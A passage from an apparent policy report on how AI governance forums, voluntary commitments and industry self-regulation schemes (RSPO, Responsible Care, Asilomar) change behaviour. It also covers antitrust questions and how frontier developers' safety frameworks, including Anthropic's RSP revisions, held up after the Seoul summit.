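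Two of the disagreements show how much the recommendations depend on who writes them. Participants were divided over whether countries need the same rules on incidents, and the readout proposes a compromise in which national systems can exchange information without being identical. Participants were also divided over whether to impose requirements before any harm occurs or build up rules in response to actual incidents. On this question the recommendations mostly favour precaution. They call on governments to make developers identify plausible incidents before release, and a participant who had argued against this could not have blocked it.

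Both readouts warn that the recommendations are ideas that gained "notable support", not a consensus. Yet the report on incidents ends by claiming that the red-line discussions reflect a "growing global consensus" that some uses and behaviours of AI are incompatible with human safety.

### Asking experts to rank the remedies

A survey can provide the numbers that a readout lacks. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers could take, in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. The researchers had started with 37 measures from the literature and shortened the list after a workshop in California. The experts said whether they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias and discrimination.

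The researchers recommend these eight measures as priorities. The figures are the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Having outsiders assess a company's testing procedures | 63–83% |
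| Independent audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Internal risk governance, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk, set by a third party | 51–78% |
| Filtering dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% |

As with the ranking of risks, the order depends on the measure. Whistleblower protection ranks third by its lowest figure and last by its highest. Of the two Athens subjects, incident reporting has more support in the survey than red lines. Incident reporting has the highest figure in the table, while barely half of the experts thought that red lines would work against at least one of the risks.

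Wide agreement that a measure works also doesn't mean that experts expect it to have a large effect. Suppose 90% of experts think one measure would cut a risk by 5%, and 60% think another would cut it by 30%, with the remaining experts in each case expecting no effect. The average expected reduction is 4.5% for the first measure and 18% for the second, even though more experts think the first would work.

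Few of the experts on the panel would have to carry out the measures. About 41% worked in academia and 40% for non-profits, but only 8% (six people) in industry. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible, but they did not estimate what it would cost or whether a parliament would vote for it. They were also told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that competent regulators oversaw it. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge these limits. The assumptions help to compare measures fairly, but they leave out much of what usually goes wrong. The later Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues does not fill this gap, because its experts judged a whole package of mitigations rather than each one separately.

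### A test for recommendations

A recommendation is easier to follow up if it names an actor, a specific action, a deadline and a way to verify that the action was taken. If no actor is named, everyone can wait for someone else to act, and if the action is vague, almost anything counts as compliance. A deadline makes it clear when the actor has failed to act, and verification means that others don't have to rely on the actor's own account.

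The table below applies this test to one recommendation from each process. An event, such as a model release, counts as a date.

| Process and recommendation | Actor | Action | Date | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI workshop: set thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards | Companies and risk assessment bodies | Yes | No | No |
| Globethics: assess existential risks | Companies | Yes, though "existential" is very broad | Before the system goes on sale | Written record, but nobody to inspect it |
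| Singapore: build harder tests of cyber capabilities | No | Yes | No | No |
| Athens, red lines: measure whether companies follow their own safety frameworks | Regulators | Yes | No | The action is itself a check on companies |
| Athens, incidents: adopt a policy for preventing major accidents | Frontier developers | Yes | Before release | Independent verification |
| Mitigation survey: audit models | Outside auditors | Yes | Before release | The audit is itself a check on developers |
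| EU code: assess and reduce the listed risks | Signatories | Yes | The Act's duties applied from 2 August 2025 | The AI Office |

The EU code does best, mainly because the Act had already set out who must act, by when, and who enforces it. The Athens recommendation on major accidents also does well as written, but no company has to follow it, and it doesn't say who would verify compliance.

The test is a little unfair to the Singapore text, because nobody can promise a scientific discovery by a certain date. But a funding commitment would pass, such as "Each participating government will spend a stated sum on cyber evaluations by the end of 2027 and publish the grants", and researchers would still direct the research.

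Globethics published twelve recommendations after its 2025 dialogue:

- **Participation.** Encourage dialogue between governments, civil society and industry; support participation by the Global South; invest in education, culture and AI literacy; and fight inequality while promoting digital sovereignty, which here means that states have the capacity to use AI and share in its benefits.
- **Oversight.** Build ethical safeguards in from the start; require due diligence and remedies; assess existential risks before sale; balance short-term and long-term risks through better reporting; and use AI to study past bias instead of making decisions.
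- **Implementation.** Connect global human rights principles to local governance; continue the conversation about putting principles into practice and measuring their impact; and involve all the affected groups in designing the measures.

None of the twelve recommendations specifies a calendar date or who would check that it is carried out. Most also lack a clear actor. For instance, digital sovereignty "shall be promoted", but the recommendation doesn't specify by whom. The education recommendation is more definite about the action, which is for schools to give critical thinking and ethical reasoning the same emphasis as coding.

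The assessment of existential risks comes closest to passing. Companies would have to identify the risks before selling a system, say how humans would oversee it, and document both. The recommendation is surprising because most of the experts at the meeting pushed back against talk of human extinction. The explanation seems to be that Globethics uses "existential" to include knowledge decay and the erosion of minority languages. A company could therefore comply by assessing the risk to minority languages without considering loss of control, or the other way round.

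Participants in Geneva complained that there were "too many initiatives and principles, not a lot of actual measures". The twelve recommendations largely have the same fault. This may be because nobody at the dialogue could commit anyone else to act, so the rapporteur could record what people wanted but not who had agreed to do it.

A recommendation can pass the test and still be pointless. For example, "Every developer will publish a safety slogan by Friday, and the host will count them" has all four parts. The test shows whether outsiders could tell that somebody had acted, so it works best alongside evidence about whether the action would help, such as the survey results.

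### What agreement leaves out

Critics of consensus say that it removes whatever people disagree about, which is often what matters most. The cases above give this some support. The Singapore organisers ruled out policy research from the start, and the EU drafters took discrimination off the compulsory list after two large companies objected. The boldest proposals come from Athens, where participants did not have to agree.

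Defenders reply that people are more likely to use a narrow agreement than a broad one that half the participants resent. Casper and Mindermann argue similarly that sharing much of the research they recommend has little or no downside for each party. This is probably true, but companies may well do things that have no downside for them without any agreement, so their following such a recommendation is weak evidence that it achieved anything.

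Narrow agreement is most useful where everybody gains from doing the same thing, as with the definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near misses as incidents. The OECD has a separate category, "hazards", for situations that could plausibly lead to harm. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. Figures based on these definitions therefore cover different things. Agreeing on one definition would take each organisation fairly little effort and make all the reports more useful.

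Consensus is less useful where one side would lose. A company that expects to pay for reducing discrimination has a reason to oppose a duty to do so, however long the discussion lasts, and a rule that everyone must agree to the wording gives it a veto. In such cases a legislature can settle the main question by majority vote and leave the details to a forum. The EU roughly followed this order, although the AI Act left the list of risks vague enough for the argument to continue during the drafting.

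Any forum can at least publish the proposals it dropped. The Athens readouts partly do this by listing the obstacles to each group of red lines, and the Globethics report records the argument over extinction. An annex to an agreed text could list the main proposals that failed, how many participants supported each, and why others objected. Without one, someone who reads only the final EU code would not learn that large-scale illegal discrimination was once on the compulsory list.

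## How a forum can change behaviour, and what older industry schemes achieved

A forum's recommendations matter only if somebody with control over money, products or rules decides to act on them. A forum can bring that about in six main ways, each of which can fail. The best evidence on whether these methods work comes from older schemes, such as those for palm oil and chemicals, because researchers have had time to measure the results.

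### Six routes from agreement to action

The simplest way a forum can change behaviour is by giving its members new information. A developer that hears how attackers got past a rival's safeguards can check its own the next day, and it needs no promise from anyone because it is protecting itself. This fails if the person who attended has no influence over the company's plans, or if the company would lose more than it gains by acting on the information.

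Participants can also learn that others agree with them. Companies that all privately favour a safety test may still not adopt it, because none of them knows what the others think. If each company would adopt the test as long as the others did (a stag hunt), a joint statement can solve this, provided they all have the same test in mind. A statement is not enough if each company would gain by skipping the test whatever the others did (a prisoner's dilemma).

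Critics can hold a company to a public promise if outsiders can see whether the company kept it. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox describe how, when outsiders can't tell, companies with poor records can join a scheme to improve their image (adverse selection) and others can sign up without doing the work (moral hazard). Membership then becomes a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), Lenox adds the problem of free riding, in which the whole industry shares the damage from a failure, so each company has less reason to prevent one.

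Technical standards can spread well beyond the forum because customers and insurers write them into contracts. But a standard may require activity rather than results. The American chemical industry's pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but set no target for how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

A forum can also create an institution whose staff keep asking questions after the meeting ends. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to King and Lenox, the institute had twice given its assessments of members to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Such an institution is of little use if its members can cut its budget or refuse to let its staff in.

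The last route is law, which also binds companies that did not take part in the forum. A forum can supply wording for a rule or show legislators that the rule has support. The legislature may still do nothing, or the regulator may lack the staff to enforce the law. Voluntary schemes can also delay a law if legislators treat a company's promise as a reason to wait, and the public may then be less protected than if the forum had never met.

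### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as deals among rivals to fix prices. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement among AI developers to slow down could count as a deal to restrict output or innovation. Existing legal protections for joint research would cover such an agreement only partly.

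This became a practical problem in September 2026, when Amodei, in calling for a slower pace, asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Six days later, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'*. They accept that any company may slow down by itself but object to the companies doing it together, which they say could leave subscribers with worse products for the same price. The court may first have to decide whether executives' public endorsements of a rival's essay amount to an agreement.

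American officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

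The companies have sent mixed signals about whether they need an exemption to cooperate on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that they needed no waiver to talk about it. But Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown.

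These positions are easier to reconcile once we separate the different things that "safety cooperation" can mean. The lawyers' analysis published by Mondaq suggests roughly this division:

| What rivals do together | Likely legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Share details of attacks, weaknesses and defences | Low. The enforcement agencies issued a reassuring statement on cybersecurity information in 2014 |
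| Test models jointly | Fairly low, if safety requires the work and each company still makes its own decisions |
| Agree on release dates, training budgets or the pace of development | High, unless Congress or the agencies change the position |

There is little official guidance for cases in between. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on a replacement in February 2026, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. New guidelines would help, mainly by clarifying when the agencies intend to sue, but private plaintiffs could still go to court.

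Lawyers also disagree about whether a slowdown reduces output. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge says the developers hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols that slowed releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output. His argument depends on how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe is likely, so a court might examine the sort of risk estimates that expert surveys produce.

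Competition law can also protect safety. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to cut emissions by more than the law required. AI developers who agree on a minimum level of testing should therefore leave each other free to exceed it.

### How to tell whether a forum made a difference

Claims that a forum "worked" can refer to any of four levels of evidence:

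1. **A document.** The forum published something, such as a standard for growing palm oil.
2. **A promise.** A company said it would follow the standard.
3. **A changed practice.** The company cleared less forest than it otherwise would have.
4. **Less harm.** More forest is standing across the region, after allowing for any clearing that moved elsewhere.

Each level is harder to show than the one before. From the third level on, we need to know what would have happened without the forum (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe this, so researchers usually estimate it from a comparison group.

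#### A false inference

Many palm oil companies have pledged to stop clearing forest. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance*, used satellite data to measure clearing in areas where companies hold permits to grow oil palm. They compared areas that supplied mills owned by companies with a pledge with those that supplied other companies' mills.

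| | Forest cleared per year, 2001–2012 | Forest cleared per year, 2018–2020 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill owner had a pledge (328 areas) | 7.10% | 0.48% | 6.6 points |
| Mill owner had no pledge (164 areas) | 7.12% | 0.62% | 6.5 points |

Deforestation fell by 93% where companies had made pledges (first row), but it fell almost as much where there was no pledge. The companies kept their pledges, but these seem to have had very little effect. Stigler and colleagues suggest that clearing fell because little forest was left to clear, palm oil prices were low, and the Indonesian government had restricted new plantations.

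This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the pledges, and their similar records before 2012 support that. But growers without a pledge may have stopped clearing to avoid losing future customers, in which case the comparison understates the effect. The margin of error is also about 1.3 percentage points either way, more than the whole rate of clearing by 2018. The study therefore rules out pledges as the cause of most of the fall, but it can't rule out a smaller effect.

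#### Willing participants

Another problem is that organisations choose whether to take part. If only companies that already test their models carefully join a forum, its members will look safer than other companies even if the forum does nothing. Companies with the worst reputations may also join because they have the most to gain, which would make members look less safe. Researchers try to correct for this by matching each member with a similar non-member, but they can match only on things they can measure, which excludes a company's intentions.

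#### Process tracing

Researchers without a comparison group can use process tracing, which means following documents and decisions in chronological order. Some clues are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a forum caused a company to adopt a new testing policy, and you then learn that the company attended. If the company had a 95% chance of attending when the forum was the cause and an 80% chance when it was not, your estimate should rise only to 34%.

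Suppose instead you find that the policy repeats an unusual phrase from the forum's draft. If the chance of that was 60% with the forum as the cause and 10% otherwise, your estimate should rise from 30% to 72%. An internal draft of the same policy dated a month before the meeting would bring the estimate close to zero.

### The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) began in 2004, and by 2017 it certified about a fifth of the world's palm oil. Its members include growers, food manufacturers, retailers, banks and environmental groups. To be certified, growers must let outside auditors check that they follow the RSPO's rules. One rule forbids new plantings that replace primary forest or land of high conservation value.

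Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2015 to compare certified plantations with similar uncertified ones in the same region. Certified plantations lost 6.6% of their forest a year, a third less than the estimated 9.8% they would have lost without certification. This effect disappeared when the researchers used a looser definition of forest. They found no effect on the clearing of peatland forest, and no convincing evidence of an effect on fires.

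Certification saved only about 21 square kilometres of forest in total, because companies mostly certified old plantations with little forest left to protect. By 2015 certified plantations held less than 1% of the forest remaining in Indonesian oil palm plantations.

Companies chose whether to seek certification, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified plantations can't show what certification achieved. Between 2000 and 2015, plantations that gained a certificate lost 84% of their forest, while uncertified ones lost 38%. But about 97% of the clearing in certified plantations happened before their owners announced that they would seek a certificate, so the gap doesn't show that certification made things worse. Carlson and colleagues also matched plantations using only their records up to 2003, before the RSPO existed. They found that, four to eight years before certification, future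 members cleared 36% more than similar plantations. Some companies may have hurried to clear land before the rules applied to them, although they may also just have been finishing new plantations.

Restrictions in one place can also push clearing somewhere else. Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020), in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, examined this in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. Near certified mills, clearing fell on land that the government had zoned as forest and rose on land zoned for farming. Their central estimate, which included these effects, was that certification had saved 52 square kilometres of forest by 2016. Even their highest estimate was less than 2% of the 14,432 square kilometres of forest that Kalimantan's oil palm concessions lost after certification began in 2009.

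There is therefore good evidence that the RSPO changed practice, but very little that it reduced harm overall. This is partly because of how it made its rules. Carlson and colleagues attribute the gaps in the standard, such as permission to clear logged forest, to the compromise that companies and campaigners had to reach in 2013.

Certification may do more where more forest remains. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, studied timber concessions in Kalimantan certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, another multi-stakeholder scheme. Certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, compared with logging concessions that had no certificate.

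### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created a scheme called Responsible Care after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The industry's trade association made the scheme a condition of membership in 1989. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, and most didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The companies ran Responsible Care themselves, so it was not multi-stakeholder, but it is one of the best-studied cases of rivals agreeing to behave better.

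Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices. They assessed their own progress, set their own targets, and reported to the association once a year. The association could expel a company for ignoring the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote about it. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains the weak enforcement, since it often limits the penalties an industry body can impose on its members.

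King and Lenox compared members' pollution with that of chemical companies outside the association and found that members improved more slowly. In data on individual plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year at the time, so members could report steady progress while polluting more than they would have outside the scheme.

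Companies that promised to pollute less may have polluted more because membership acted as a "smoke screen". It protected their reputations, so they had less need to earn good ones by cutting pollution. But some companies may have joined because they expected trouble with their plants, which matching would not detect. The studies give strong evidence that the early scheme did not help, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

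In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the scheme's vice-president replied that the association had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a security programme that outsiders verify. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) explains that every member needed third-party certification from 2005. The results above therefore apply to the scheme before outside checks were compulsory. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that a federal report credited his research with a direct role in improving the scheme. If so, published criticism helped bring about an improvement that a decade of meetings between members had not.

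### A review of 40 schemes

MSI Integrity, a non-profit that studied multi-stakeholder initiatives for a decade, reviewed 40 of them in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). It concluded that they were useful for dialogue and learning but did not hold companies to account for human rights abuses or give victims a remedy. It blamed this largely on their design, which gave companies a great deal of influence and the people at risk very little.

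Defenders of these schemes can fairly reply that many began where governments were doing nothing, so the alternative was often no protection. The review also mostly examined how the schemes operated, without a comparison group like those in the palm oil studies. A scheme can have a badly designed board and still reduce harm a little, as the RSPO's record on deforestation suggests. The criticism about remedies is harder to answer, because whether victims have somewhere to complain can be checked directly.

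### Asilomar, 1975

In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to set up an advisory committee, which it did that October.

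About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February. Most were biologists, along with some lawyers and journalists, so the meeting was barely multi-stakeholder. They agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions matched to four grades of risk. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment, and laboratories had to follow them to keep their grants.

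Process tracing provides good evidence that Asilomar influenced the rules. The NIH committee first met directly after the conference, and the guidelines took the same basic approach. However, the committee already existed because of the letter, and public concern might have led to some regulation anyway. The conference probably influenced the content of the rules more than whether they were made at all.

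In 1981 the NIH withdrew grants from Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried gene therapy on patients abroad without the required approval. But its guidelines did not bind companies that took no public money. Congress considered several bills to cover these companies and passed none, although some cities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, made their own rules.

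Asilomar clearly changed practice, since laboratories adopted containment measures they had not used before. Whether it reduced harm is unknown. No epidemic followed, but later evidence suggested the experiments were less dangerous than scientists had feared, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years.

### Which features went with real change

King lists three things that successful schemes tend to have: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, clear and impartial evaluation, and a forum where members can revise the rules. The cases above mostly fit the first two.

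| Scheme | Who checked | What an offender could lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSPO certification | Outside auditors | The certificate, and buyers who insist on it | Slower clearing in certified plantations, little effect on the total |
| Responsible Care before 2002 | The companies themselves | Membership, though nobody was expelled | Members improved more slowly than non-members |
| Asilomar and the NIH guidelines | Local safety committees and the funder | Research grants | Laboratories adopted the precautions; effect on harm unknown |

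This is suggestive, but three cases can't show which feature matters most. The successful schemes had both audits and penalties, so either could explain their success. Outside auditors don't guarantee that a scheme will work. Campaigners have questioned the credibility of the RSPO's auditors, and an auditor can enforce only the rules that members have agreed to. The RSPO also shows that controlling access to buyers gives a scheme little influence over companies that can sell to somebody else.

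### How far the comparison with AI holds

Researchers could study the palm oil and chemical industry schemes because others had already collected the data. Satellites photograph forests, and American law requires factories to report toxic emissions. Nobody outside an AI company can see most of its training runs or safety tests, so broken promises are harder to detect and their effects harder to measure.

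There are also too few frontier developers for a good comparison. Carlson and colleagues had 163 certified plantations and about 2,000 others to choose from. Suppose there were six AI developers, three inside a forum and three outside. Even if the forum had no effect, there would be a one in 20 chance that all three members improved more than all three non-members. In practice, most of the leading developers attend the same forums, which leaves hardly anyone to compare them with.

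The NIH could set conditions in 1976 because it paid for much of the research, whereas private investors and customers pay for frontier AI. Governments, which also buy AI systems, could refuse to buy from companies that fail an audit, but a company with enough other customers might accept the loss. Speed is another difference. The RSPO took five years to issue its first certificate in Indonesia, and several generations of AI models would appear in that time.

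The small number of AI developers may make cooperation easier than it was in the chemical industry. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups cooperate more readily than large ones, because a big member may gain enough from the common good to provide it even if others don't contribute. The chemical association had about 180 members, many of them too small for the public to notice. A handful of AI developers can watch each other more closely, and a disaster at any one of them would damage the reputation of the rest.

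## Whether AI developers changed what they do

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired a Bletchley roundtable on what frontier developers should do to build more powerful models responsibly. Her summary, which the UK government published, credits companies with "significant progress" on their safety policies but says better ones are needed "in months, not years". It also says company policies are a baseline and can't replace government standards.

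Six months later, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris. This sequence is the easiest to trace from a roundtable to company behaviour, because each step produced a dated document.

### Frameworks that already existed

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit, so the idea can't have come from the summit. Anthropic's policy may well have influenced the summit instead, since the official subject of Donelan's roundtable was "Responsible Capability Scaling policies", nearly the same name.

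OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, about seven weeks after Bletchley. Google DeepMind published one on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. In its own review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for both. The timing suggests that the summits may also have contributed, and Google DeepMind may have wanted something to show in Seoul. Outsiders can't separate these influences without seeing internal documents.

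Four large developers also agreed at Bletchley to let government testers examine models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### The promise at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The companies agreed the text with the two governments rather than at a roundtable, but the text meets the request made at Donelan's roundtable.

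AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight commitments. Companies must assess the risks of their frontier models, including before release. They must set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they chose them, and define them clearly enough to tell when a model has crossed one. They must also describe what they will do if that happens. They promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risk below the threshold.

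The Seoul text does well on the first three parts of the test for recommendations (an actor, an action, a date and a check). It names the companies and the document they must publish, and sets the Paris summit as the deadline. But nobody was responsible for checking the frameworks or what companies did with them. Companies could also withhold commercially sensitive details, and could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

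Four more companies joined later, making 20. METR keeps a list of who has published what, and comparing two editions of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives this picture:

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published between Seoul and the Paris deadline | Naver, Magic, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) |
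| Missed the deadline but published soon afterwards | NVIDIA |
| Published something else | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Of the 16 original signatories, ten had published a framework by the deadline, counting xAI's draft, which it later replaced with a final version. The total had reached twelve companies by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and was still twelve in the December 2025 edition. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the eight companies without a framework are all three Chinese signatories but also five from elsewhere.

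The result is worse by a stricter standard. The Midas Project, an American group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meeting every part is demanding, and Meta, which published a detailed framework with gaps, did much more than Mistral, which published none.

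#### Did the deadline make a difference?

The publication dates are good evidence that it did. Eight companies published in the almost nine months between the two summits, six of them (Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) in the last two weeks. If the companies had published at random times, we would expect fewer than one of the eight to do so in those two weeks.

The Seoul commitments probably determined when these six frameworks appeared, and perhaps whether some of them appeared at all. The case that the commitments had an effect is weaker for Microsoft and Amazon, because the EU was already drafting a code that would require large developers to have a framework. It is weakest for the three companies that had published before Seoul, which were also among the leading developers.

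Publishing a framework is only the first of the four levels of evidence, though. A company can publish one and still develop its models as it would have anyway.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, based mostly on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that followed the best practice already adopted by any of these developers on each criterion would score 54%.

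The gap is widest in governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them. A company that copied the best peer on each point would score 75% on governance, but the median company scores 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks score zero for internal audit. Only Anthropic's framework describes in detail a senior executive responsible for risk.

The low scores partly reflect the choice of criteria. All six researchers did this work at SaferAI, a French non-profit, and adapted the criteria from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of the six. They acknowledge that a young industry will naturally compare badly with aviation. They scored what the documents promise rather than what companies do, so a careful company with a short framework would get a low mark.

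At Seoul, the companies promised thresholds clear enough to show whether a model had crossed one. But Stelling and colleagues report that every company scores below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, often because the thresholds rely on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". In many frameworks, the company also says only that it "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", so it would be hard to show that it had broken its promise.

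Some evidence suggests that a framework can change practice. Anthropic says its policy led it to build classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on this level of protection in May 2025. The account is Anthropic's own, but the classifiers exist and customers encounter them. The policy predates the Bletchley summit, so this is better evidence that frameworks change practice than that forums do.

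### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic has published more about its revisions than the other companies, which makes it the easiest to criticise. In October 2024 it disclosed several small breaches of its policy. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the limit to six months.

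In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards for the first time and narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that weapons misuse was more likely to come from users getting round the safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when Anthropic was not yet applying the safeguards.

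The largest change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0 drops this language. Anthropic now promises unconditionally to keep the protections it already has, and lists more demanding ones, such as security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, as recommendations for the whole industry.

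#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic says it eased its safety restrictions mainly because of "a collective action problem". If it paused while others went ahead, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive, speaking to TIME, questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

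Anthropic gives other reasons in the announcement. One is that it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models know enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but passing those tests doesn't show that they are dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous results make that difficult.

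Another reason is that governments had moved slowly. A third is that no company could meet the highest security levels alone. RAND describes the top level as "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argue that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, if doing so would trigger a pause. They write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they disliked the new version at first but came to think it better than a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

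#### A conditional promise

An appendix to the new policy sets out when Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model, meaning one that could do or greatly speed up the work of a large, first-rate research team. It will delay such a model if it has a clear lead over everyone else. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have catastrophic risk under control, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

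The second condition is close to how a sensible player behaves in a stag hunt. In the earlier two-player example, restraint made sense if the other developer was at least two-thirds likely to hold back too. That threshold is harder to reach with more players. If Anthropic has four rivals, and each is independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just below two-thirds.

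The Seoul commitments should have helped with this, since they were meant to show each company that others had promised the same thing. Less than two years later, the company with the highest-scoring framework said it couldn't count on its rivals. This seems to me stronger evidence of what the commitments achieved than the number of frameworks is.

#### Was it a broken promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its pledge, and that some have concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth much. Williams and Freund reply that the old pledge was never absolute. A footnote in the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second version, in October 2024, widened this to cover any rival about to cross a threshold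 without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was.

The new policy also fits poorly with what Anthropic signed at Seoul. That promise not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case didn't depend on what competitors did. Anthropic did follow the Seoul procedure for changing its approach by publishing the new version and its reasons. In April 2026 it added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which adds no commitment because any company can do that.

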